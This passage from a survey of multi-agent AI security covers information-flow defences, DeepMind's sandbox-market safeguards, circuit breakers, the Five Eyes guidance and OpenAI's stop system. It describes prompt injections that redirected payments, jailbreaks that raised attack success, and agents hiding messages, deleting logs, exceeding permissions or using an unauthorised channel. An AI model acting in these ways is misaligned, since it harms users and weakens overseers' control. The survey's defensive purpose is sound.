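They also don't report how many legitimate tasks the protected system completed. The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job, but the cleaning step wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If this rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, the chance of at least one false alarm is

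1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 0.29

or 29%.

### Flexible agents and enforceable rules

CaMeL's planner has to anticipate every step of a task before any document has been read, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when a document shows that one is needed. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this restriction caused most of the failed tasks under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL. In some of these tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program that had requested the data continued as if they were correct.

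Strict policies add to the problem because many ordinary requests depend on outside text. Garby and colleagues cite a test on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks in which CaMeL completed 7 with policies on. TypeGuard, which enforces similar rules through a programming language's type checker, completed 15 without policies and 8 with them. No policy can accept instructions from a genuine document and reject them from a forged one if both documents have the same labels.

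One compromise is to allow exceptions to the rules. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can declare, before it reads anything untrusted, that a particular piece of outside data may influence a sensitive action. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing a file whose payment instructions the user had asked the agent to follow. Without the exceptions, the agent blocked that attack but could not do the task.

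*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design in which a subagent can use tools freely until it reads untrusted data. After that, its labels limit the calls it can make. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation from a known publisher could justify looser rules than an anonymous web page. This would help with genuine invoices if suppliers signed them, but a signature would not stop a dishonest supplier.

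The remaining cases usually go to the user. Frequent requests can lead to the consent fatigue that NIST describes, and Willison worries that most users can't write good security policies. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* similarly argues, under the heading of psychological acceptability, that people should be able to apply protection correctly as a matter of routine. Strict rules seem best suited to repetitive work with a few dangerous actions, such as payments. Open-ended research needs more freedom, so it is safer to give a research agent few ways to cause harm.

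### Checking sequences of actions

A policy that examines one call at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many calls. Lotfi and colleagues give two examples, neither of which requires an attacker. In one, an agent managing a 5G network repeatedly lowers the priority of emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but together they prevent the service from recovering within the required time. In the other, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, but together they break a rule on how long patients must stay under observation.

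CaMeL's plans make some of these checks possible before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* converts the planner's program into a diagram of its possible states, and a model checker, a program that searches every path through such a diagram, looks for violations. For an agent that responds to security alerts, the rules might include

AG(isolate computer ⇒ approval already given)

AG(ticket opened ⇒ AF(ticket resolved or escalated))

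AF means "eventually, on every path". A policy could enforce the approval rule if it remembered earlier calls. The ticket rule is harder to enforce one call at a time, because it is broken when a required action never happens. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the path that leads to it, which the planner can use to repair the program before any tool has run.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for this setting. *CaMeLoT* caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result does not show how often the method is needed. On AgentDojo, the method fully covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. Most of the other six depend on facts known only during a run, such as who can currently read a shared file. The checker also approximates loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

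Agents that improvise have no complete plan to check, so a monitor has to follow their actions as they happen. A rule against sending any email after the group has read private files would stop the two-agent leak in the office example, but it would also block every harmless email for the rest of the job. Labels allow a narrower rule that blocks only emails that depend on the files.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to teams of agents. It labels the original request and carries the labels through delegated tasks, messages and tool calls. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data outside, until it has checked the whole chain that led to them. Across four benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 69.3% to 12.7%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. Each harmful task took 3.7 extra model calls and 8.8 extra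 seconds.

*SafeFlow* gives a weaker guarantee than CaMeL because a language model assigns some of the labels and reconstructs parts of the chain. Fixed rules make the decision from these records, but an attacker may be able to mislead the model that creates them. When Dai and colleagues combined the harmful requests with known techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, their success rate rose to between 19.1% and 32.3%.

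*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) uses enforcement software, rather than the agents' own accounts, to track sensitive data. The software records sensitive values, such as a phone number, when a monitored source returns them, and checks later actions by any agent for the same values. Its record covers only the sources and tools it monitors. A company can monitor all of its own agents' tools, but once data reach another company's agent, the other company's software has to carry the labels forward and enforce the rules.

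## Google DeepMind's proposal for sandboxed agent markets

A company can enforce its own labels and limits, but it can't make other companies' agents respect them. The operator of a shared market could enforce common rules by admitting only agents that follow them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such markets in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). Their proposal is based on a hypothesis about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do.

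### Could general intelligence first appear in a group?

Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. Most safety research instead assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses trends, and an orchestrator combines the results. None of them could have written the report alone. If such combinations covered enough kinds of work, the network would have general abilities that no developer had tested.

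The main argument is that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialist agents and send each job to whichever agent suits it. Protocols such as MCP and A2A make those specialists easier to find and hire. Agents can also exchange information faster than people can. If connecting them becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards, and a better orchestrator could suddenly make the network much more capable.

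Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. It cites most models' inability to complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but METR now puts the best public models at up to 27 hours. A more capable model has less need for partners. Agents may also cooperate less well than the hypothesis requires. In tests by Berdoz and colleagues, groups of small models often failed to agree on a number. And copies of one model share its blind spots, so their complementary skills have to come from different tools and data.

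The case for protecting groups of agents holds even if this hypothesis is wrong. Two agents are enough to leak the files in the office example, and hundreds took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.

### What a sandbox economy is

The idea of a controlled market comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. A sandbox economy's permeability is the extent to which events inside it can affect the outside economy, and vice versa.

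If agents paid one another directly from their owners' bank accounts, a faulty pricing program could empty those accounts within minutes. If they instead traded in credits, and each owner could convert at most 1,000 euros a day, the same fault could cost an owner no more than 1,000 euros in a day, which would give someone time to notice it.

Sandbox economies also differ in whether anyone designed them. The examples in the table are illustrations.

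| | Little contact with the outside economy | Much contact with the outside economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A test market with play money | A supervised market with limits on payments and data |
| Unplanned | Agents that trade among themselves because few shops accept them | Agents that buy and sell across the open web |

A completely sealed market would be useless to the agents' owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that without intervention, an unplanned, highly permeable market will emerge. No single company can prevent this, because permeability depends on everyone's choices. A company that restricts its own agents may lose business to competitors that don't.

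### Rules built into the market

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of safeguards, and the first is the design of the market itself.

The proposal begins by insulating the market. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, code and messages before they took effect outside. This assumes the operator knows every channel in and out.

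The market could also use fees to discourage agents from burdening others. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so the market could charge more for entries that resemble existing ones. It could also charge for each message. At 0.1 cents per message, an agent would pay 20 cents for 200 messages and 10,000 euros for 10 million. The operator has to estimate the harm to set such fees, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that this is difficult because duplicate data are sometimes useful.

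The market would keep tamper-evident audit logs so that investigators could trace harm to its source. It would also have circuit breakers, explained below. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. This depends on the registry being honest and the owners being more than shell companies.

To base reputation on past performance, *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests verifiable credentials, which are statements with a signature that anyone can check. For example, a marketplace might certify that a seller has completed 500 orders. A buyer's agent can verify the signature but still has to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

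Agents would also pay a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they cheated. If cheating earns *g*, the market detects it with probability *p*, and the cheat keeps the gain either way, a deposit *B* deters a purely profit-seeking agent only if

*pB* > *g*

If the market catches one cheat in five, deterring a fraud worth 1,000 euros requires a deposit of more than 5,000 euros. Honest newcomers would have to pay the same deposit.

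Smart contracts would withhold payment until the agent had met the agreed conditions. Ordinary code can check whether a room costs less than 200 euros, but not whether a market analysis is good. The proposal therefore adds AI judges, which attackers may be able to manipulate.

The remaining market rules limit what agents can reach. Each agent would register a role that determines its tools and data, and filters would scan shared pages and databases for planted instructions. The market would also be divided into sections with monitored gateways between them, which address the weakness in the office example. The operator could quarantine a group of agents if the group's abilities or use of computing power suddenly jumped.

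### Agents, overseers and the law

The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent. An agent would have to resist attacks, run in its own sandbox, follow its owner's intentions and keep records that people can interpret. There would also have to be a reliable way to stop the agent and any work it had delegated. Otherwise, an owner could shut down the travel agent while the hotel agent carried on booking. Certificates would show that agents met these standards, but the tests behind them would cover only the attacks that the testers tried.

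In the third layer, monitoring, software would track how money, data and computing power move through the network and look for tightly connected groups that are becoming much more capable. Independent inspectors could investigate and intervene, using attack tests to find weaknesses and forensic tools to reconstruct failures. *Virtual Agent Economies* divides this work into three tiers, in which automated overseers flag suspicious activity, a second automated system can freeze a transaction while it gathers evidence, and people decide the hardest cases. This only works if the automated systems can identify those cases.

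The fourth layer is legal. When several agents contribute to a loss, it may be impossible to tell which one caused it. Both papers suggest borrowing from company law, which can hold a firm liable without first identifying the employee at fault. This works for a lasting group with money, but five agents that meet for ten minutes to arrange a delivery have no shared assets, so their owners would need insurance or a joint fund. Insurers could charge more to cover risky agents, although they would need data on how often such agents cause losses. The layer also includes common standards, limits on how much power one group can accumulate, and international agreements to prevent safe havens.

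Tomašev and colleagues expect the combination to be robust if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently misses 10% of attacks, only

0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or one attack in 10,000, gets past them all. But the judges, filters and overseers may all run on similar language models. If just 1% of attacks deceive every one of them for the same reason, at least one in 100 gets through.

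### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Circuit breakers come from stock exchanges, where programs already trade faster than people can react. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, described the crash of May 6, 2010 to the US Senate as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:42 p.m., the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9% for the day, and five minutes later it was down 9.16%. It then regained most of that five-minute fall in about a minute and a half. One stock opened above $40, traded for a cent, and closed above $40.

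Regulators found that a firm had used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, which Chilton (2010) valued at over $4 billion in *Crash Cart*. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavy trading among other programs therefore made it sell faster.

Some firms stopped trading as prices fell. Schapiro acknowledged that they may have acted properly, because their risk models showed too much danger. But when many firms withdrew at once, few buyers remained, so precautions that were sensible for each firm made the market less stable.

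The existing market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because its first threshold was a 10% fall. Duffy (2010) testified that a smaller one on the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds after prices there fell 12.75 points in about half a second. Futures then stopped falling while shares continued to drop, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange and had an interest in presenting its safeguard favourably. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* also reports that futures prices stabilised after the pause.

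The rules changed over the next three years, as SEC's *Investor Bulletin* sets out.

| Rule | Measurement | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old market-wide rule | One-day fall in the Dow | 10%, 20% or 30% | Trading halts across the market |
| Single-stock rule, 2010 | Price change within five minutes | 10% for S&P 500 shares | That share pauses for five minutes |
| Limit up-limit down, 2013 | Distance from the average price over the previous five minutes | 5%, 10% or 20% for most shares | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
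| New market-wide rule, 2013 | One-day fall in the S&P 500 | 7%, 13% or 20% | A 15-minute halt at the first two levels before 3:25 p.m., and closure for the day at the third |

The single-stock rule reacted only after a trade, so mistaken trades set it off. Limit up-limit down prevents the extreme trade. The new 7% threshold would probably have stopped trading during the flash crash, since the S&P 500 fell about as far as the Dow.

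### A circuit breaker for agents

An agent network has no single indicator of its condition comparable to prices on a stock exchange. Tomašev and colleagues suggest measuring sudden rises in transactions between agents, unusual concentrations of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools.

An operator who monitors only total traffic could easily miss an attack. The worm on Microsoft's platform caused only about eight model calls a minute. If 100 agents normally made 50 calls a minute between them, the worm would have added 16%. Counting how many agents a single request reaches would have revealed more, provided the software passed the request's identifier from one agent to the next. An operator could also watch for one recipient collecting private data from many owners.

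The choice of limit determines the number of false alarms. Suppose a market averages 1,000 messages a minute with a standard deviation of 50, and the counts follow a normal distribution. A year has 525,600 minutes. A limit of 1,150 messages, three standard deviations above the average, would produce about

525,600 × 0.00135 ≈ 710 false alarms a year.

A limit of 1,200 would produce about 17. Real traffic comes in bursts, so both figures are probably too low.

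If each full halt delays work worth 2,500 euros, the lower limit costs about 1.8 million euros a year and the higher one about 42,500. The lower limit is worth having only if faster detection saves more than the difference. If the first response is instead to slow down only the suspicious agents, at 50 euros each time, the lower limit's 710 false alarms cost 35,500 euros. The proposal has tiered responses, from higher fees for a few agents to a pause of all non-essential activity.

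A halt causes delay and can also leave tasks half finished. For example, an agent may have paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel, so the system needs a safe way to resume. An attacker could also flood the network to trigger a halt.

After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades in 326 securities, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a passport number. A circuit breaker for agents therefore has to work more like limit up-limit down, holding back irreversible actions until someone has checked them.

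Within a company, the owner can set the limits, but the operator of a shared market may earn money from every transaction and so have a reason to set them high. For US shares, exchanges propose the rules and the SEC approves them, and agent markets could divide the job similarly. The markets would also need to coordinate with each other. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, and Schapiro reported disagreement over whether this attracted buyers or sent orders to other exchanges.

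Tomašev and colleagues want some triggers kept secret so that agents can't stay just below them, unlike stock-market limits, which are public. Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether an operator treats everyone equally, but an independent auditor who knew the limits could check.

### Testing a market with simulated customers

Microsoft has built a market where researchers can test such rules. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. The customers' agents looked for restaurant meals or building contractors, asked questions, received offers and paid. The data were synthetic and no real money changed hands.

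A purchase counted as suitable only if it met all of the customer's requirements. The customer's benefit was

*U* = *VF* − *P*

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 for a suitable purchase and 0 otherwise, and *V* is twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $20 on average, *V* is $40. Paying $18 at a suitable restaurant gives a benefit of $22, while paying $18 at one without the required outdoor seating gives a loss of $18.

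When the software gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But as the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

Bansal and colleagues then let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, some spread fear about competitors, and others used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though a strong injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. The attacks were handwritten, and the models are now old. The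 generated strategies that made GPT-5.1 sell coffee at a loss suggest that resistance to familiar tricks may not extend to strange ones, and Huang and colleagues mention a similar pattern in GPT-5.4.

Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, although the smallest gap, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, was 60% against 13.3%. Taking the first offer does no harm if all offers are equally good, but otherwise businesses gain more from answering quickly than from improving their prices or service. Bansal and colleagues think the habit also helps explain why more choice led to worse purchases.

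A market rule might fix this without changing any model. The operator could collect offers for 30 seconds and deliver them together, so that a faster answer would have no advantage. The better models might then compare the offers fairly, since they showed little preference for the order of businesses in search results. The simulation supports DeepMind's view that market rules matter, but it does not test most of the proposed safeguards. The simulated market had no lasting reputations, deposits or circuit breakers, and its agents did not learn from earlier purchases.

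### Leaks, captured reputations and powerful operators

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a sandbox is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and that every channel to that world is a possible leak. Human approval will not secure those channels at scale. If 10,000 agents each request ten approvals a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the market needs about 208 full-time reviewers. Agents can also communicate elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did on their unauthorised message board.

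Reputation systems give attackers a new target. The DeepMind proposal would let the market quickly revoke a distrusted agent's credentials and freeze its deposit, so a false accusation could do far more damage than the one on Microsoft's platform did. Signed credentials are harder to fake than votes, but attackers may target the issuer instead. An issuer may also be reluctant to refuse credentials to sellers who pay it.

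The operator could see who trades with whom, set fees, decide who may enter and freeze assets. Tomašev and colleagues describe the capture of this infrastructure by powerful people or a patchwork AGI as a critical vulnerability, but they don't specify how to prevent it. Google, DeepMind's parent company, might become such an operator, since it has already launched protocols for agents' messages and payments.

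Google DeepMind's researchers also argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe messages between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning. This is plausible for payments and tool calls but less convincing for conversation, where agents can hide messages in ordinary text.

Nobody has yet run the full set of 27 safeguards at scale, and many of them exist only as research ideas. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. Each trial would have a clear goal and a limited budget, and people could take over if it failed.

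### Dividing the power instead

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (March 2026), Ruan objects that current agents plan their work, carry it out and judge the result themselves. To prevent any one party from controlling the whole process, Ruan proposes splitting these jobs among three independent branches, modelled on the separation of powers in a state.

For the hotel booking, the legislative branch would write the 200-euro limit and the other conditions into a smart contract. The executive branch, here the hotel agent, would find the room while running in protected hardware that can prove which program it ran. The judicial branch would check the proposed booking before any money moved and pass disputes to a collective body. A deceived hotel agent could then not change its limit or approve its own booking.

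The check before an irreversible action is the most useful part of the proposal, and a company could add one without adopting the rest. As with voting, its value depends on the judge not making the same errors as the agent it checks.

Ruan's full design divides decisions among three branches but puts them all on one blockchain, with deposits and penalties in its own token. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which backs that blockchain and so has an interest in the design. If voting power depended on token ownership, wealthy holders could capture the system, much as an operator could capture DeepMind's market. Ruan supports the design with a worked example of an international financial settlement but has not yet reported a test with running agents. The design also calls for eight types of contract and more than 60 governing institutions, which goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to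 keep protection mechanisms small and simple.

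## The Five Eyes guidance: managing risk before agents are deployed

Companies are already using agents without waiting for supervised markets. On 1 May 2026, six government cyber security agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which advises on how to use agents safely. The agencies were the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and the NSA from the US, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). These five countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The law firm Mayer Brown, in its summary *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls this the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents.

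The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could simplify or drop a task instead. This advice is hard to reconcile with the document's first sentence, which says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Until standards and test methods mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This means that work should continue when an agent fails, people should be able to undo what it did, and any damage should stay within set limits.

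One incident shows why reversibility matters. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it could not undo the removal. Permission to make bookings should not have allowed it to change other people's bookings.

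### Five categories of risk

The guidance sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, such as a calendar agent that can read everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets up the system. For example, software that checks permissions only at start-up may keep acting on an approval that should have lapsed.
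- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows an attacker. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused a result.

The risk categories overlap. In the example for behaviour risks, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. It could delete them only because it had write access to the whole file system, which is a privilege risk. The categories are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to classify incidents.

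### Structural risks

The guidance illustrates structural risks with a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent that hand tasks to one another. Before any attacker is involved, a small flaw in their coordination makes them keep replanning and passing on unclear subtasks, which multiplies messages and tool calls until the system runs short of resources. Some steps then fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented results that others accept as true. While the system is in this state, one agent picks a malicious outside tool, which sends back harmful instructions that compromise a second agent. Because the other agents trust the second agent, the attacker can spread false information and reach sensitive data.

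The agencies recommend analysing the whole system as well as its parts, because a team looking only for intruders would miss the first half of this sequence, and one looking only for software faults might stop after fixing the coordination flaw.

The agencies also describe several ways such a sequence can start. An attacker can overload a system with inputs that demand a lot of computation, or publish a tool under a name that resembles a trusted one. Agents tend to prefer tools with persuasive descriptions, so the agencies recommend a standard description format without persuasive language. Tools and agents that load new software while running may bring in code that nobody has reviewed.

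To limit the spread, the agencies recommend separating agents by function, controlling what passes between them, and keeping high-risk agents in their own sections of the network. Agents should have no write access to the logs. These measures address the weakness in the office example.

The agencies recommend that agents authenticate their calls with mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", which means that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS can't ensure this, because it only has both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity to each other. The receiver knows who is at the other end but has no proof that would convince anyone else, which would require a signature on the message itself.

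### OWASP's list and the MAESTRO method

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, had published a list for agents five months earlier. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries, which range from hijacked goals and poisoned memory to rogue agents, and two of which are mainly about networks.

Entry ASI07 is insecure communication between agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* defines it as faking, intercepting or manipulating messages by exploiting weak authentication or integrity checks. The security company Aikido lists as remedies mutual TLS, signed messages, protection against replayed messages and authenticated discovery of other agents. None of these would have stopped the relay attack on Microsoft's platform, because the intermediary was a genuine agent and nobody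 altered its message on the way.

Entry ASI08 is cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through agents, tools and workflows. Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* argues that faults in ordinary software services are easier to contain. A broken service may crash, whereas a broken agent can keep producing plausible text that the next agent accepts. Agents also form new connections while they run, so a map of connections drawn at launch soon becomes incomplete. According to SC Media, OWASP's warning signs include faults that spread rapidly and faults that spread from one customer's part of a system to another's. An operator could use either sign to trigger a halt.

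Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI07 or ASI08. Four months later, Microsoft's live tests supplied direct evidence for both, with the fake auditors for ASI07 and the worm for ASI08.

Companies can use MAESTRO, a method Ken Huang introduced through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025, to find where threats could occur in their own systems. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. The method divides a system into seven layers: the models, the data, the software frameworks that run the agents, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the ecosystem in which agents interact with other agents and users. Analysts list the threats in each layer and then look for attacks that cross layers. For example, a poisoned document in the data layer might cause an agent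 to send false information to another company's agent in the ecosystem layer.

MAESTRO's layers help analysts examine parts they might otherwise overlook, such as the monitoring software. The Five Eyes categories cover causes more fully, and the guidance also assigns its measures to designers, developers, vendors and operators. All three depend on analysts knowing which connections exist.

### A purchasing agent, from planning to wider access

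In the guidance's main example of privilege risk, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. It gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

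The agencies describe only how this set-up fails, but their recommendations can be combined into a procedure for preventing that failure. The details and figures below are illustrative.

The company starts by mapping what the agent reads and what it can do. Suppose it reads suppliers' emails, draft contracts and the results of a price-comparison tool, and it can send email, edit contracts and approve payments. Outsiders can influence all three inputs, so there are

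3 × 3 = 9

routes from outside text to a potentially harmful action. The map also has to include agents that rely on this one, such as an accounts agent that pays every invoice it approves.

Next, the company lists the possible failures. The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that examines each important action in four ways. For approving a payment, these are:

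- The agent fails to approve a genuine invoice, and the supplier stops deliveries.
- The agent approves a false invoice.
- The agent approves the payment at the wrong time, for instance before the goods arrive.
- The agent lets a monthly payment continue after the contract has ended.

Only the second failure necessarily involves something false, so a search for attacks alone could miss the other three.

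The company can then limit permissions, starting with the ability to edit contracts, whose removal closes three of the nine routes. It can also split the agent in two, so that one agent reads the suppliers' material and fills in a form with fixed fields, while the other sees only the form and can pay only suppliers on an approved list. As with the electrician's invoice, the company also has to limit the amount. Credentials expire after each job, the software checks permissions at every call, and neither agent can change its own permissions.

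How much freedom an action gets depends on its possible damage and on whether the company can undo it.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an order | Yes | The agent acts alone |
| Order up to 500 euros of goods from an approved supplier | Usually, by cancelling or returning them | The agent acts alone, within a daily limit |
| Pay a larger invoice | Often not | A person approves it |
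| Change a supplier's bank account | Yes, but perhaps not the payments already sent there | A person confirms it with the supplier by phone |
| Delete a log | No | The system holds the request until a person has reviewed it |

The agencies suggest that several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. As with voting, a second agent helps most if it checks different evidence, such as the delivery record.

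The first stage should be low-risk. For a few weeks, the agents might only draft orders for office supplies, for an employee to correct and send. The corrections show how often the agents make mistakes.

Before giving the agents any money, the company decides what will stop them. Triggers might include a payment to a new account, more than 20 orders in an hour, or a failure of the monitoring software. The agencies want designers or operators, and never the agent, to decide when a person must approve something. A spending limit covers failures that trigger no alarm:

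maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

With a limit of 2,000 euros a day and a weekly check of the accounts, the company could lose 14,000 euros. A daily check would reduce this to 2,000.

The company should also rehearse its recovery by having staff cancel the agents' credentials, return to an earlier version of the software and place urgent orders by hand. Staff should then look for everything that relied on the agents' output, because the accounts agent might otherwise keep paying invoices approved before the stop. Restoring the software doesn't recover money already paid, so the exercise should include contacting the bank.

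Finally, the company widens access only as evidence accumulates. Suppose the agents handle 300 orders without a serious error. If errors are independent and each order has the same probability *p* of one, the highest error rate still compatible with this record at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

At 10,000 orders a year, an error rate of 1% could still mean 100 serious errors. Handling 3,000 orders without a serious error lowers the upper bound on that rate to about 0.1%, or ten errors a year. These figures are of little use for estimating the risk of deliberate attacks. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the company needs records from real work as well as tests. It should add one permission at a time, withdraw it if problems appear, and redraw the map whenever it changes a model or tool.

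### A stop prepared in advance

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the company's controls from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company has built to stop models in its own research. The system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains how Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's number. When the job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software running the model rejects every request. Some stops are automatic, and 日本時事新聞's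 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training halts if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The worm on Microsoft's platform caused about eight model calls a minute, so a stop that took 35 seconds would have allowed roughly five more. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or system decides to stop the job, and detecting the problem may take much longer. Stopping a model's output also doesn't recall emails or payments that have already been sent.

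OpenAI can do this because every request in its research system passes through software it controls. A company that rents models from several suppliers would need a similar checkpoint between its agents and those models. Refusing all requests during a fault is sensible for research but could be dangerous in a hospital, so the guidance also recommends designing agents to keep some functions when others fail.

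### NIST's standards for agents

NIST may produce more detailed standards. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme, launched in February 2026, to help agents act securely for their users and work with one another. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three parts as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury gives 9 March as the deadline for comments on agent security and 20 March for submissions to listening sessions.

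NIST is also planning control overlays, which select and adapt measures from its general catalogue of security controls for a particular use. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The multi-agent overlay could turn broad advice, such as controlling handoffs, into requirements an auditor can check. Companies that deploy agents before it is final have to choose their own controls.

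### Voluntary, largely untested and written for one owner

The Five Eyes guidance is voluntary, and the companies that most need it may be the least likely to adopt it. Voluntary documents can still affect what companies do, however. Pillsbury expects that NIST's standards for agents may influence procurement requirements and supervision by regulators. A government could likewise refuse to buy agents from suppliers that ignore its agencies' advice. This would put pressure on suppliers that want government contracts, but not on someone running an agent at home.

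The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. The guidance makes more than 100 recommendations without ranking them or reporting how well they work on agent networks. The agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. This also weakens their advice to expand access based on evaluations.

Some of the measures the agencies recommend don't depend on predicting an agent's behaviour. An agent with no access to the payment system can't use it, even if testing missed a problem with the agent. Experiments also give some basis for ranking the recommendations. A sandbox that deletes its files after each session stopped *AgentWorm* completely. Trust scores, which the agencies also recommend, often made groups more vulnerable when an attacker behaved well during grading. A company with limited time should therefore start with isolation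 and narrow permissions.

Many of the recommendations also assume that the network has a single owner. The agencies call for a trusted registry that excludes unknown agents and for unified logs of all exchanges between agents. An open network like Moltbook has no single owner. Each participant can still limit what its own agent accepts, spends and discloses, and companies that work together regularly can agree by contract to keep compatible records.

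Partial adoption can protect others too. Suppose a worm's reproduction number is *R* and a share *s* of agents, spread evenly through the network, never pass it on. The worm then dies out if

*R*(1 − *s*) < 1, or *s* > 1 − 1/*R*

For *R* = 1.5, just over a third of the agents would need protection. Zhang and colleagues estimated *R* values of 2.0 and 4.2 for *AgentWorm*, which would require protecting 50% and 76% of agents. Real protection is imperfect, and a few unprotected agents with many contacts could keep a worm spreading. Developers of popular agent programs could reach these levels of protection by turning it on by default, without every owner having to read the guidance.
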